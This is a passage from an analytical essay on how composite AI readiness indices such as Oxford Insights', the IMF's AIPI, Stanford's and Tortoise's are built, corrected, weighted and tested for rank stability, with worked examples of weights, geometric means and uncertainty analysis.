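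In December, Asia Business Daily's *Policy Leadership but Infrastructure Falls Short... Korea's AI Readiness Overtaken by China* reported that South Korea had lost its place near the top because of weak AI infrastructure and public sector adoption. The newspaper concluded that Korea had to shift its AI strategy towards infrastructure and execution. The corrected figures raised Korea's infrastructure score from 63.4 to 68.2 and put the country back ahead of China.

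Governments have also treated rises in rank across the redesign as progress. In *+14 spots in a year* (2025), Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation presented the country's climb as a sign that it was moving towards global tech leadership. Cambodia's telecommunications ministry called a move from 145th to 118th "remarkable progress", according to *Cambodia Moves Up Government AI Readiness Index* (2026) by the state news agency AKP.

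Oxford Insights has done little to discourage this. Iida and colleagues explain why they changed the index and say they will refine their approach again in 2026. But they also report that Spain rose from 31st to 13th and Jamaica from 122nd to 99th, without warning that the two editions measure different things. The closest Oxford Insights comes to a caution is in its 2022 and 2023 reports, which say that a change in score can't always be connected to a particular policy or event. The Blavatnik School of Government, by contrast, tells readers that its new index is not directly comparable with the previous one.

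An earlier edition shows how strongly new indicators can affect the results. In 2022 Oxford Insights added two indicators, on data governance and open data policies, to the part of the index called Data Availability. Rogerson, Hankins and colleagues (2022) reported in *Government AI Readiness Index 2022* that the average score for that part fell by 10 points from the year before. They took the fall as a sign that governments needed to manage data better. Governments may have needed to, but they hadn't become 10 points worse at it in a year. Adding the indicators also put South Korea, Japan and Singapore at the top of that part of the index.

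### Governments that work to the index

A government can also make a higher rank a goal. According to *Are We Ready for AI?*, Saudi Arabia's national strategy for data and AI aims for a place among the "top 15 countries globally in AI" and in the top ten of an open data index. The AI target, as quoted, isn't tied to a particular ranking, but Saudi Arabia would meet it in the corrected Oxford index, where it is 15th.

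*Are We Ready for AI?* treats this as an example of governments that "invest for the index". It also says the United Arab Emirates set up high-profile AI ministries and recruited foreign talent partly to rise in innovation rankings. Brazil and Chile, by contrast, worked on ethics and rights, which earned them little credit in the rankings. These examples are plausible, but motives are hard to prove, because a government that wants an AI industry would recruit talent even if no one ranked it.

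The Policy Capacity pillar would tempt such a government. Four countries score a perfect 100 on it, and their overall ranks are 3rd (the United Kingdom), 9th (Australia), 40th (Serbia) and 52nd (Egypt). Their ranks can differ this much because a country can plan well and still lack computing power. But the pillar is supposed to measure whether governments can implement their policies as well as design them. Türkiye scores 77 on it, although Iida and colleagues write that commitments in its national strategy from several years ago "remain unfulfilled".

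Full marks for Policy Capacity can also lift a country above others that do better on the other five pillars. Egypt has a simple average of 56.8 on those five and Uruguay has 61.6, but Egypt ranks three places higher because it scores 100 for Policy Capacity and Uruguay scores only 61.5. Egypt can't score more than 100 on that pillar, so any further rise will have to come from the other pillars or from another redesign.

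Some efforts to influence a ranking are harmless or even helpful. A ministry that supplies a missing statistic in response to Oxford Insights' call for evidence makes the index more accurate. But a ministry with spare staff and good English will find this easier than one without them.

The World Bank's Doing Business ranking shows how badly a ranking can go wrong when governments care about it. It compared 190 economies on how easy their rules made it to start and run a company. The Bank ended it in September 2021, after finding irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. China ranked 78th in the 2018 edition but would have ranked 85th with corrected data. A law firm hired by the Bank concluded that China's data had been changed because of pressure from the Bank's own leadership, while the Bank was seeking more capital from its member countries. The Bank's chief executive at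 the time rejected that account.

The problem there arose inside the publisher, which had other business with the countries it ranked. Oxford Insights also has business with countries it ranks, through its consulting. This is a good reason to want public data and a clear record of every correction, though it doesn't suggest that anyone has altered an AI ranking.

Defenders of rankings reply that competition can push governments into useful reforms. India's record in Doing Business offers some support for this. Its government set out to reach the top 50, and the country rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. Some of the reforms in those years were substantial, including a new bankruptcy law in 2016. But the Bank measured India only in Delhi and Mumbai, so faster paperwork in those two cities could raise the whole country's rank. The Bank also changed its method during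 those years, which makes India's rise as hard to interpret as Egypt's.

The evidence is weaker for AI rankings. New Zealand lost points in 2023 for having no national AI strategy, and by 2025 it was the only OECD member without one. It has since published a strategy and appointed an expert panel, and its 2025 budget included NZ$277 million for tuition subsidies and research in science and engineering. It now has 92 points for Policy Capacity and ranks 37th. Iida and colleagues don't say that the ranking embarrassed ministers into acting. It may have, but being the last OECD member without a strategy would have been embarrassing anyway.

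## How formulas and weights set the order

A publisher can reorder the countries in a ranking by changing the formula, even when nobody disputes the data. Suppose an index scores three countries from 0 to 100 on infrastructure, skills and governance. The last three columns show their overall scores under three formulas.

| Country | Infrastructure | Skills | Governance | Equal weights | Half the weight on infrastructure | Geometric mean |
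|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 50 | 66.7 | 72.5 | 64.6 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 65 | 68.3 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| C | 55 | 75 | 80 | 70.0 | 66.3 | 69.1 |

With equal weights, C comes first and A last. With weights of 0.5 for infrastructure and 0.25 each for skills and governance, A scores 0.5 × 90 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.25 × 50 = 72.5, and the order reverses. Raising the infrastructure weight from 0.33 to just above 0.40 is enough to reverse the order fully, if skills and governance share the remaining weight equally.

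Both orders are reasonable. A has much better infrastructure and C is much better governed, so which should rank higher depends on how many points of governance a point of infrastructure is worth.

### Weights as rates of exchange

In a weighted average, the weights set how much of one indicator makes up for a loss in another. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, prove that these weights can't measure importance, although most people read them that way and publishers usually choose them with that in mind. Suppose infrastructure has a weight of 0.5 and governance a weight of 0.25. A country that loses one point on infrastructure loses 0.5 from its score, and each extra point on governance adds 0.25, so it needs two points of governance to get back to its old score. The number needed is always the infrastructure weight divided by the governance weight,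 whether the country is very well governed or barely governed at all.

A rate of exchange between indicators depends on their units of measurement, whereas their importance shouldn't. In the earlier example of secure internet servers, one small financial centre has 100,000 per million people and the next highest country has 10,000. One point out of 100 stands for 1,000 servers per million people with the financial centre in the sample, but only 100 without it. Removing the centre therefore cuts the number of servers needed to make up for a one-point fall in broadband to a tenth, even though the weights stay the same.

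The AIPI shows how odd the rates can become. Its four pillars have equal weights, but they hold very different numbers of indicators.

| AIPI pillar | Indicators | Weight of each indicator in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 10 | 2.5% |
| Skills and labour market policy | 11 | 2.3% |
| Innovation and openness | 6 | 4.2% |
| Regulation and ethics | 2 | 12.5% |

One point on either regulation indicator adds as much to a country's AIPI score as five points on fixed broadband. A country could fall from the best broadband in the world to the worst and keep the same score if business executives' opinion of its digital law rose by a fifth of the scale. Probably no one at the IMF thinks these two changes matter equally. The ratio is this high because the regulation pillar has only two indicators, and a third would cut the weight of executives' opinion from 12.5 to 8.3 percent.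 The ratios between indicators also differ by country, because a missing figure raises the weight of the other indicators in its pillar.

A publisher could instead ask experts which countries they consider equally ready. If they judge that a country with 60 for infrastructure and 50 for skills is as ready as one with 50 and 70, then 10 points of infrastructure are worth 20 points of skills, so infrastructure should have twice the weight. Two such judgements are enough to fix three weights that add up to one. Munda and Nardo consider this the only consistent way to set weights for an average, but they admit that it is very complex in practice. The method also assumes that the scores are certain, and those from the AIPI's opinion surveys are not.

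For a publisher that wants weights to express importance, Munda and Nardo recommend counting wins instead of averaging scores. In the example, C beats B on skills and governance, and B beats A on the same two pillars. If all three pillars are equally important, the order is C, B, A, and it would stay the same if A's infrastructure score were 71 instead of 90. The method's main drawback is that it ignores how far ahead a country is.

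### Averages that limit compensation

An ordinary average lets A's 90 for infrastructure fully make up for its 50 for governance. High scores make up for low ones less in a geometric mean. The publisher multiplies the three pillar scores and takes the cube root, so A gets ∛(90 × 60 × 50), or 64.6.

The geometric mean puts A 2.0 points below its ordinary average, C 0.9 points below, and B, whose scores are nearly even, less than 0.1 points below. In a geometric mean, a percentage gain in one score offsets an equal percentage loss in another, so a point adds more where a country's score is low. Raising A's governance score from 50 to 51, a 2 percent gain, makes up for losing about 1.8 points on infrastructure.

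The order of A, B and C doesn't change here, but a geometric mean can separate countries that tie on an ordinary average. The two countries described earlier both average 0.55, but the geometric mean is 0.47 for the one with uneven pillar scores and 0.55 for the other.

The United Nations switched the Human Development Index to a geometric mean in 2010 for this reason. The switch may have little effect on a ranking as a whole. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores how prepared jurisdictions are for the possibility of sentient AI, reports a rank correlation of 0.982 between its arithmetic and geometric rankings, with the average jurisdiction moving by about one place. Countries with one very weak pillar can fall further under the geometric mean.

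Whether to limit how much a high score on one pillar can make up for a low score on another depends on what the pillars measure. A country can use a lot of AI despite high tariffs, but not without electricity. Min-max scaling also gives the lowest country on an indicator a 0, which makes its geometric mean 0 regardless of its other scores, so a publisher who multiplies indicators has to start the scale a little above zero.

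### Effective weights

A pillar can affect the order only if countries score differently on it. Suppose an index has two uncorrelated pillars with equal nominal weights. Infrastructure scores have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread around their average) of 20 points, and governance scores have one of 5. Each pillar's contribution to the variance of the total, which is the square of its standard deviation, is its weight squared times its own variance:

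infrastructure: 0.5² × 20² = 100

governance: 0.5² × 5² = 6.25

Infrastructure therefore accounts for 100/106.25, or about 94 percent, of the variance, and governance for about 6 percent. Although the weights are equal, the ranking depends almost entirely on infrastructure.

To make the contributions equal, the publisher would need weights of 0.2 for infrastructure and 0.8 for governance. A country could then make up for losing four points of infrastructure by gaining one point of governance. In general, one set of weights can't give both the intended trade-offs and the intended influence on the ranking, so the publisher has to decide which matters more. Governance should have little effect on the order if countries really are governed about equally well, but that small effect is a fault if their scores are close only because the indicator is crude.

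Correlation between pillars also changes their influence. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration after scaling all three to the same spread. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, publications have an R-squared of 0.23 with the total score, while teaching and administration have 0.66 each. The three figures add up to more than 1 because teaching and administration overlap. By this measure, publications have about a third as much influence as teaching, despite the equal weights.

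Paruolo and his colleagues then measured the influence of each part of six real indices. They asked how much the variance of the total score would fall, on average, if all countries had the same score on one part. In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a nominal weight of 11 percent and GDP per person 33 percent. Holding enrolment fixed would have removed 81 percent of the variance, and holding GDP fixed would have removed 84 percent. The index's four indicators were so closely correlated that Paruolo and his colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic".

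In the Sustainable Society Index, by contrast, two pillars had equal weights, but one accounted for about two thirds of the variance and the other for less than a tenth, because some pillars were negatively correlated. The researchers also looked for weights that would give each part of an index its declared importance. For four of the five indices they tried, some parts would have needed negative weights, which would penalise countries for doing well on them.

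Parts of Tortoise's Global AI Index are also strongly correlated. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) found correlations of 0.83 to 0.86 among research, development and commercial ventures in the 2023 edition. Together these three carry 64 percent of the nominal weight and behave almost like one large pillar, so a country weak in all three will struggle to make up the difference elsewhere.

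Campello and colleagues regard the overlap as double counting. They kept Tortoise's weights but used a formula that gives less credit for strength in two correlated areas. In their preferred version, the top four countries kept their ranks, Canada swapped places with South Korea, and Israel swapped with Germany. But correlation doesn't prove that two areas are redundant. A country may need both researchers and companies to build AI, even if countries that have one usually have the other.

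If the publisher provides pillar scores, readers can roughly check how much each pillar affects the order. They can use a spreadsheet to calculate each pillar's correlation with the total and square it. If two pillars with equal weights get 0.8 and 0.1, the second hardly affects the order. This method can miss relations that don't follow a straight line, but *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (2017) presents tools that can detect them.

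### How one extreme country flattens the rest

Min-max scaling can unintentionally reduce an indicator's effective weight. In the data for Stanford's 2024 edition, the United States attracted $67.22 billion of private AI investment in 2023, and China, in second place, attracted $7.76 billion. If the lowest country had none, the United States would score 100, China would score 11.5, and a country with $1 billion would score 1.5. The tool's other 35 countries would all fall in the bottom eighth of the scale, so the indicator would separate the United States from the rest but do little to order the others.

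Taking logarithms before scaling spreads the countries out. On a logarithmic scale, going from $10 million to $100 million counts as much as going from $1 billion to $10 billion. If the lowest country had $10 million, China would score 76 and the country with $1 billion would score 52. *AI Investment Potential Index 2025* (Addo, Melonio and colleagues, 2025) used logarithms for its most lopsided indicators and square roots for moderately lopsided ones.

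A logarithm shrinks differences between large values more than differences between small ones, so whether it helps depends on the comparison. The full gap of nearly $60 billion between the United States and China matters for judging where companies can afford to train the largest models, but the logarithms are more useful for comparing Portugal with Poland.

Another option is standardisation, which measures how many standard deviations a country is from the average. This gives all indicators the same spread, but Paruolo and his colleagues expect it to work less well when a few countries are far ahead of the rest. It also makes scores harder to compare over time, since the average and spread change from year to year.

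### How publishers choose their weights

The indices differ in how they set their weights. The table includes the AI Investment Potential Index, which Addo and his colleagues built for the Agence française de développement (AFD), France's public development bank.

| Index | Method | Nominal weights, in percent |
|---|---|---|
| AI Preparedness Index | Equal weights for pillars | 25 for each of four pillars |
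| Government AI Readiness Index 2024 | Equal weights for pillars | 33.3 for each of three pillars |
| Global AI Index 2023 | Judgement and completeness of data | Research 26, commercial ventures 24, talent 15, development 14, infrastructure 11, operating environment 6, government strategy 4 |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2024 | Points assigned by experts | Research and development 28.6, economy 22.9, infrastructure 17.1, policy and governance 11.4, responsible AI 5.7, education 5.7, public opinion 5.7, diversity 2.9 |
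| AI Investment Potential Index 2025 | Fitting to investment deals | AI articles 30.7, government effectiveness 11.1, data privacy 6.8, mobile connectivity 6.4, population 6.0, thirteen others 39.1 |

**Equal weights** are easy to explain and hard to adjust to favour a particular country. They also make sense when nobody knows which conditions matter most, which the IMF says is the case for AI. But they still depend on a judgement about how to group the indicators. If the IMF had used three equal pillars, with its two regulation indicators in the same pillar as the six on innovation and openness, each regulation indicator would have had a weight of about 4 percent instead of 12.5 percent.

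Tortoise reduced the weight where many countries lacked figures. This sensibly keeps rough estimates from deciding the order, but it also means that an important topic can lose weight because governments publish little about it. Research papers and investment deals are easy to count, and research and commercial ventures together have half the total weight. Small changes in weight can also affect the order. When Campello and colleagues moved one percentage point from the operating environment to infrastructure, Canada and South Korea swapped places.

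**Points assigned by experts** determined Stanford's weights. Four senior members of the team scored the pillars and indicators from 0 to 10, and the team used the median. This lets people who know the subject make their judgements openly, and users who disagree can change the weights with sliders on the website. But four people from one team is a very small panel, and their weights mix importance with quality of data. For example, Fattorini and colleagues considered education and responsible AI relatively important but gave each of these two pillars only 2 points out of 10, largely because the data covered some countries better than others. They gave three indicators a weight of zero because each covered less than 40 percent of the countries.

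Multiplying the pillar and indicator weights shows that having a national AI strategy was worth 4.4 points out of 100 in Stanford's 2024 edition, more than the gap between fifth place and ninth. Attracting the most private AI investment in the world was worth 3.6 points, so the United States got less credit for its $67.22 billion than a country could get for publishing a strategy. The four experts probably would not have chosen this if asked to compare the two directly.

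**Principal component analysis** takes the weights from the data, so nobody has to decide which indicators are important. It gives the most weight to indicators that vary a lot and move together. In an index with many indicators of telephone and internet access, it may give those a lot of weight just because they all rise with income, and give little to a measure of retraining that doesn't. Paruolo and his colleagues add that such weights are hard to interpret or explain to the public, and cite an index of product market regulation that switched to a simpler method. The IMF used principal component analysis to check only the weights within each pillar, so it didn't test whether the pillars should count equally.

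### Fitting weights to an outcome

The AFD's method comes closest to basing the order on evidence. Addo and colleagues counted AI investment deals in each country over the past decade, including venture capital rounds and company takeovers. They trained several statistical models to predict the number of deals from 19 indicators. The most accurate was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 500. Each tree sorts countries through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has published more than a certain number of AI articles.

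The researchers measured how much each indicator reduced the decision trees' prediction errors, scaled these figures to add up to one, and used them as weights in an ordinary weighted average. The number of AI articles had a weight of 30.7 percent, and having an AI strategy had a weight of 2.3 percent.

This has an advantage over asking experts, because the weights can be checked against the data, and an indicator that sounds important but doesn't help predict anything gets little weight. The forest predicted the number of deals with an R-squared of 0.867. The researchers also used cross-validation, which means training a model on nine tenths of the data, testing it on the remaining tenth and repeating this until every tenth has served as the test. That makes it less likely that the model just memorised which countries had many deals.

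But it is circular to use this method to show that the index measures readiness. A high score means that a country resembles those that have already attracted many deals. Comparing the scores with those same deals can't validate the index, because the deals determined the weights. A fair test would use deals from later years, or a different outcome such as how many firms use AI. The R-squared of 0.867 measures how well the random forest fits the data, not how well the index does. The forest can account for thresholds and combinations, such as research mattering more in countries with stable governments, but the index can't because it is a weighted average.

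The weights also depend on which outcome they are fitted to. Large countries tend to have more deals and more articles, so it isn't surprising that one count predicts the other. Weights fitted to the share of small firms using AI might be completely different.

The weights are also easy to mistake for causes. In *AIIPI 2026*, the newest edition of the AFD's index, Taieb, Zanuso and colleagues (2026) sensibly keep the 2025 weights so that readers can compare the two years. But they describe all 18 indicators with a weight above zero as levers that can strengthen a country's investment potential, and they advise every country to make research a top priority because it has the largest weight. The random forest doesn't show that publishing more articles brings in more deals. Investment may pay for research, or a large technology industry may produce both. The list of levers also includes population,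 with a weight of 6 percent, which finance ministers can do little to change.

The remaining indicator, access to electricity, got a weight of zero, even though AI can't run without electricity. The weight is probably zero because nearly everyone in most countries has electricity, and other indicators, such as the quality of mobile connections, already identify the countries where many people don't. Access to electricity then adds nothing to the forest's predictions. A government that used the weights to guide its spending would wrongly conclude that it could neglect its power grid.

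## Testing how far the ranks move

A published rank comes from one set of choices about data, scaling, weights and averages. Anyone who relies on it needs to know how many places the country would have gained or lost if another competent team had built the index. A computer can estimate this by rebuilding the index thousands of times with different plausible choices.

### Rebuilding the index with different choices

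Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, proposed two techniques for judging how reliable a composite index's rankings are. Uncertainty analysis measures how far the ranks move, and sensitivity analysis finds out which choices move them. An uncertainty analysis has five steps:

1. List the choices that could reasonably have gone another way, such as how to fill gaps in the data, how to normalise, which weights to use and which kind of average.
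2. Set the options for each choice. For example, the weight on infrastructure might be anything from 15 to 35 percent, and the average might be arithmetic or geometric.
3. Draw one option at random for every choice, then compute the scores and rank the countries.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and record every country's rank each time.
5. Report a rank interval for each country, such as the range that contains 90 percent of its ranks.

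The three countries from the weighting example show what comes out. A is strongest on infrastructure, C on skills and governance, and B is nearly even across all three. If every possible set of weights is equally likely, these are the chances of each position:

| Country | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37% | 2% | 61% |
| B | 2% | 95% | 3% |
| C | 61% | 3% | 36% |

B is almost certainly second, so its 90 percent interval covers only that place. A could be first or last but is hardly ever second. Their average ranks would not show this difference, because they are close, at 2.2 for A and 2.0 for B.

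The width of an interval depends on the options in step 2. Letting the weights vary by two percentage points produces narrow intervals for almost any index, while allowing any weights produces wide ones. Readers should therefore check the options before comparing intervals from two publishers.

Varying the choices together also matters. *The Sentience Readiness Index* reports separate checks, one that moves the two largest weights by five percentage points and another that switches to a geometric mean. Under the geometric mean, Italy fell from 24th to 29th because its scores were uneven, with 5 for professional readiness and 55 for its research environment. If the weights had changed too, Italy might have fallen further or hardly at all, and separate checks can't show which.

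### Finding the choice that moves a country

Sensitivity analysis divides the movement among the choices. Its basic measure is the first-order index:

S = Var(E[R | X]) / Var(R)

Here R is a country's rank and X is one of the choices, such as the weights. E[R | X] is the country's average rank when X is fixed at one option and everything else varies. The analyst computes that average for every option, then divides the variance of the averages by the total variance of the rank to get S. An S of 0.8 means that this choice alone accounts for 80 percent of the variance in the country's rank.

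Suppose a country gets these ranks:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10 | 12 |
| Expert weights | 20 | 30 |

The four ranks have a variance of 62. The country averages 11th with equal weights and 25th with expert weights. Those two averages have a variance of 49, so S for the weights is 49/62, or 0.79. The averages for the two types of mean are 15th and 21st, with a variance of 9, so S for the type of mean is 0.15. The remaining 0.06 comes from the combination of the two choices, because the geometric mean lowers the country's rank by two places with equal weights but by ten with expert weights.

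Paruolo and colleagues used the same kind of ratio to measure effective weights, with the parts of the index in place of the choices.

The share of uncertainty that each factor causes doesn't measure how much the ranks move in total. *Maritime Connectivity Vulnerability Index* (2026), which scores 185 economies on their shipping links, reports 1,000 simulations with varying weights, data and normalisation. The weights caused 83 percent of the uncertainty in the ranks, noise in the data 16 percent and normalisation less than 1 percent. But the rank correlation stayed above 0.95 in every simulation, so even the weights moved the ranks only a little.

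### Tortoise's ranking under random weights

Campello and colleagues ran the most detailed published test of one of the four main AI rankings. They used the 2023 edition of Tortoise's Global AI Index, which scored 62 countries on seven criteria. They varied only the weights and the formula for combining the criteria, so the test leaves out any uncertainty in Tortoise's data and scaling. The newer edition covers 83 countries, and its ranks may be more or less stable than the 2023 ranks.

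The main test set each of the seven weights at random between 0 and 1, ranked the countries, and repeated this many times, counting how often each country landed in each position. A country that came fifth in 300 of 1,000 draws, for instance, would have a 0.3 probability of being fifth. Most countries had a low probability of landing in the position that Tortoise had published. The United Kingdom's most likely position was not its published 4th place.

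To turn the draws into a single ranking, the researchers compared countries in pairs and placed the one that scored higher in more than half of the draws above the other. They also ran a version with random weights that kept Tortoise's order of importance, from research (largest) to government strategy (smallest). The table shows where Tortoise's top ten ended up.

| Country | Published rank | Random weights | Random weights in Tortoise's order |
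|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Canada | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| South Korea | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Israel | 7 | below 10 | 5 |
| Germany | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Switzerland | 9 | below 10 | 6 |
| Finland | 10 | 8 | below 10 |

The United States and China keep their ranks under any weights, and Singapore and the United Kingdom keep theirs as long as the weights follow Tortoise's order of importance. Among the countries that always stay in the top ten, South Korea moves the most, gaining two places when the weights are unrestricted and losing three when research must have the largest weight.

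Campello and colleagues measured the overall change with the Kendall distance, the share of country pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. It is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for exactly reversed ones. With unrestricted random weights, the distance from Tortoise's ranking was about 0.3, meaning that around 570 of the 1,891 pairs among the 62 countries changed order. Keeping Tortoise's order of importance for the criteria only reduced the distance to 0.26. When the researchers also adjusted for correlated criteria, it was 0.20 or 0.31, depending on the adjustment.

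For a weighted average, this procedure gives the same order as equal weights, even though random weights sound neutral. Suppose one country has a higher simple average on the seven criteria than another. Every draw of weights has an equally likely counterpart in which each weight is subtracted from 1, so 0.9 becomes 0.1 and 0.7 becomes 0.3. The first country's leads in the two draws add up to its lead when every weight is 1. That lead is positive, so the first country must score higher in at least one draw of each pair, and therefore in at least half of all draws.

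The United Kingdom falls from 4th to 7th because equal weighting reduces the combined weight of research and commercial ventures from half of the total, in Tortoise's index, to two sevenths. Someone who thinks research is several times as important as a government strategy has no reason to prefer the equal-weight ranking.

Campello and colleagues conclude that their rankings are more robust than Tortoise's. With unrestricted weights, the median distance from the individual draws was about 0.1 for their rankings and 0.25 for Tortoise's. But they built their rankings from those draws, so a smaller distance is unsurprising. The probabilities are more useful because they show which countries' positions depend on the weights.

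The study also suggests that the top of a ranking is a poor guide to how much the rest moves. With Tortoise's exact weights, the researchers' preferred adjustment for correlation only swapped two neighbouring pairs in the top ten. But the Kendall distance was 0.21, which means about 400 pairs of countries changed order. Nearly all of those pairs must be among the other 52 countries, where they would make up about 30 percent of all pairs.

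### The IMF's check on the AIPI

The IMF has published only one robustness check of the AIPI, which compares simple averaging with principal component analysis. In its documentation, the IMF calls the two sets of results "equivalent" but doesn't report the correlation between them or the largest change in any country's rank.

Those figures matter because very similar rankings can still treat individual countries quite differently. The formula for a rank correlation is

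ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the number of places a country moves and n is the number of countries. The AIPI has overall scores for 165 economies since the 2024 revision. If the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.99, Σd² would be about 7,500. That is an average squared move of 45, so a typical country would move almost seven places. Most people would call a correlation of 0.99 equivalent, but a finance minister whose country dropped seven places might not.

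The check also had little chance of finding a problem, because it kept the four pillars equally weighted. It seems to have kept the same normalisation and treatment of missing data too.

The regulation pillar is the extreme case. It has only two indicators, so each counts more than an indicator in any other pillar. When two positively correlated indicators have the same spread, the first principal component always weights them equally. If staff rescaled the two to the same spread first, as analysts usually do, the check could not have found any difference in this pillar.

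A better test of the AIPI would vary the pillar weights, try a geometric mean, and leave out the opinion surveys in some runs. The IMF has the indicator data to do this. The test would help even a government that only wants to find its weakest pillar, since the choice of method could also change which pillar looks weakest.

### Stable ranks and valid ranks

Principal component analysis and simple averaging tend to give similar results when the indicators are highly correlated. In the maritime index, two of the three components have a correlation of 0.964. Principal component analysis gives the three components weights of 0.36, 0.35 and 0.29, which are close to a third each. The resulting ranking has a rank correlation of 0.999 with the equal-weight ranking.

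The arithmetic behind this is simple. Take ten indicators with the same spread and a correlation of 0.8 between every pair. One publisher averages five of them, and another averages the other five. Averaging keeps what the indicators have in common and shrinks what is particular to each one, so the correlation between the two indices is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2/5) = 0.95

The two indices share no indicators but rank countries almost identically. If the correlation between indicators were 0.2 instead, the correlation between the two indices would be only 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/5), or 0.56.

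A ranking can be stable under reweighting simply because all its indicators follow the same underlying condition, whether that condition is AI readiness or national wealth. Stability rules out the objection that the order is an accident of the weights, but not the objection that the index measures something other than AI readiness.

Errors in the data can also go undetected in this test. If all 10,000 versions of an index use the same executive survey from 2019, the rank intervals will be narrow even if the answers are out of date. An analyst can add random noise to the figures, as in the maritime simulations, but this doesn't simulate a survey that is wrong in the same direction for a whole region.

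Auditors don't want an index's indicators to agree too closely. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, say that the parts of an index should correlate positively but not strongly, and treat any correlation above 0.92 as a warning. Above that level, an index is very stable but could drop most of its indicators without losing much. If the parts are weakly correlated, the ranking depends more on the weights, and the pillar scores are more informative than the total.

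### Which AI indices publish rank intervals

The Global Index on Responsible AI is the clearest recent example of an AI index with published intervals. Adeleke and colleagues report a test of the 2026 edition with auditing software from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). The test covered 135 countries and 47 versions of the index. Of these versions, 42 combine one of seven normalisation methods, one of three sets of weights and one of two kinds of average. The other five use only the order of countries on each indicator or pillar.

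| Country | Rank | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1–1 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| Ukraine | 44 | 26–49 |
| India | 46 | 37–55 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |

China's rank is close to the best in its interval and South Africa's is close to the worst in its own, probably because of the weights. The publisher gives 60 percent of the weight to AI policy, 30 percent to general conditions such as the rule of law, and only 10 percent to the work of civil society groups. Equal weights more than triple the share for civil society, which would help a country with active civil society groups and hurt one without them. China's 42nd place therefore depends heavily on the publisher's choice of weights.

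Changing the normalisation had little effect on the ranks, and changing the weights had more. Switching to geometric averages had one of the largest effects, particularly when combined with equal weights. A geometric average penalises very low scores heavily, and many countries score zero on some survey questions. Missing data mattered for a few countries. Antigua and Barbuda and Palestine moved ten or more places when the auditors left missing figures blank instead of estimating them.

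The published intervals are narrower than the full test would suggest. They cover only the 15 versions with linear scaling and arithmetic averages, and exclude each country's highest and lowest rank. Adeleke and colleagues explain that this fits their chosen method and is easier to interpret. That is a fair reason, but the intervals therefore leave out one of the choices that moved countries most. Even among the linear versions, about a third of countries shifted by more than ten places.

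None of the four main publishers appears to offer anything similar. Oxford Insights gives each country in its 2025 index a single rank, without an interval. Its January correction moved the Philippines six places with no change in the method, which gives a rough idea of how wide an interval might be. Because the firm publishes its dataset, outside researchers could run the full analysis. Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that slight changes in weight can significantly affect the ranks of countries below the top few. The sliders on Stanford's website let users try one alternative at a time but don't show how the ranks change across thousands of them. The researchers suggested that a later version might let users test different ways of filling gaps.

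The JRC audits digital indices, including the Network Readiness Index, a composite index from which Oxford Insights once took a figure. In its fifth audit of that index, the JRC (2026) checked how the modelling assumptions affect the results and found the index reliable and statistically coherent. No JRC audit of the four main AI rankings seems to be public, although the centre's experts helped develop the OECD.AI Index. The OECD says that its index is not intended as a country ranking and that readers should interpret year-to-year changes with care.

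### Telling a gap from a tie

Without a full uncertainty analysis, a reader can still work out how much the weights would have to change to reverse two countries. Suppose country X is ahead of Y overall, and the publisher moves some weight from a pillar where X does relatively well to one where Y does. The shift that makes the two equal is

shift = overall gap / (X's lead on the pillar that loses weight − X's lead on the pillar that gains it)

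In Stanford's 2024 edition, the United Arab Emirates scored 22.72 and France 22.54. If the Emirates were 10 points ahead on one pillar and 10 behind on another, moving just over 0.9 percentage points of weight from the first pillar to the second would reverse their order (0.18/20 = 0.009). No panel of experts can judge weights that finely. The United States scored 70.06 and China 40.17. Even if the United States led by the full 100 points on one pillar and trailed by 100 on another, reversing their order would take a shift of about 15 percentage points. The real gaps between their pillar scores are far smaller than that, so it would actually take a much bigger shift.

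The same formula explains why Canada and South Korea swapped places when Campello and colleagues moved 0.01 of weight from the operating environment to infrastructure. With criteria scored from 0 to 100, such a small move can close a gap of at most two points, and usually much less, so Canada in 5th place and South Korea in 6th were effectively tied.

If one country scores higher than another on every pillar, no set of pillar weights can reverse their order. Where the publisher provides pillar scores, readers can quickly check whether one country leads another on all of them.

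Rank intervals are harder to use for comparing two countries. If they don't overlap, as with the United States and China on the responsible AI index, the order holds under nearly all of the choices the analyst tried. But overlapping intervals don't prove a tie. Two countries with strong infrastructure may both range from 20th to 30th because both rise when infrastructure counts for more, yet one may rank above the other in 98 percent of the runs. The share of runs in which each country ranks higher shows whether one has a clear lead, and a publisher that has done the simulations can easily report it. A share near 50 percent is a tie. The threshold for a clear lead is a matter of convention, though 90 percent seems a sensible minimum.

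Some publishers already group countries whose scores are almost equal. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* gives France 88.8 points, the United States 88.7 and Norway 88.5, and advises readers to treat the three as one cluster.

The middle of the AIPI table is nearly as crowded. Between India and Sri Lanka in 2024, one place corresponded to about 0.003 on the scale from 0 to 1. A country in this range would gain about one place if executives' opinion of its digital law rose by 2.4 percent of the scale, and about four places if it rose by 10 percent.

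## Comparing one index with another

An index can have very stable ranks and still measure the wrong thing. Comparing it with indices from other publishers can reveal this.

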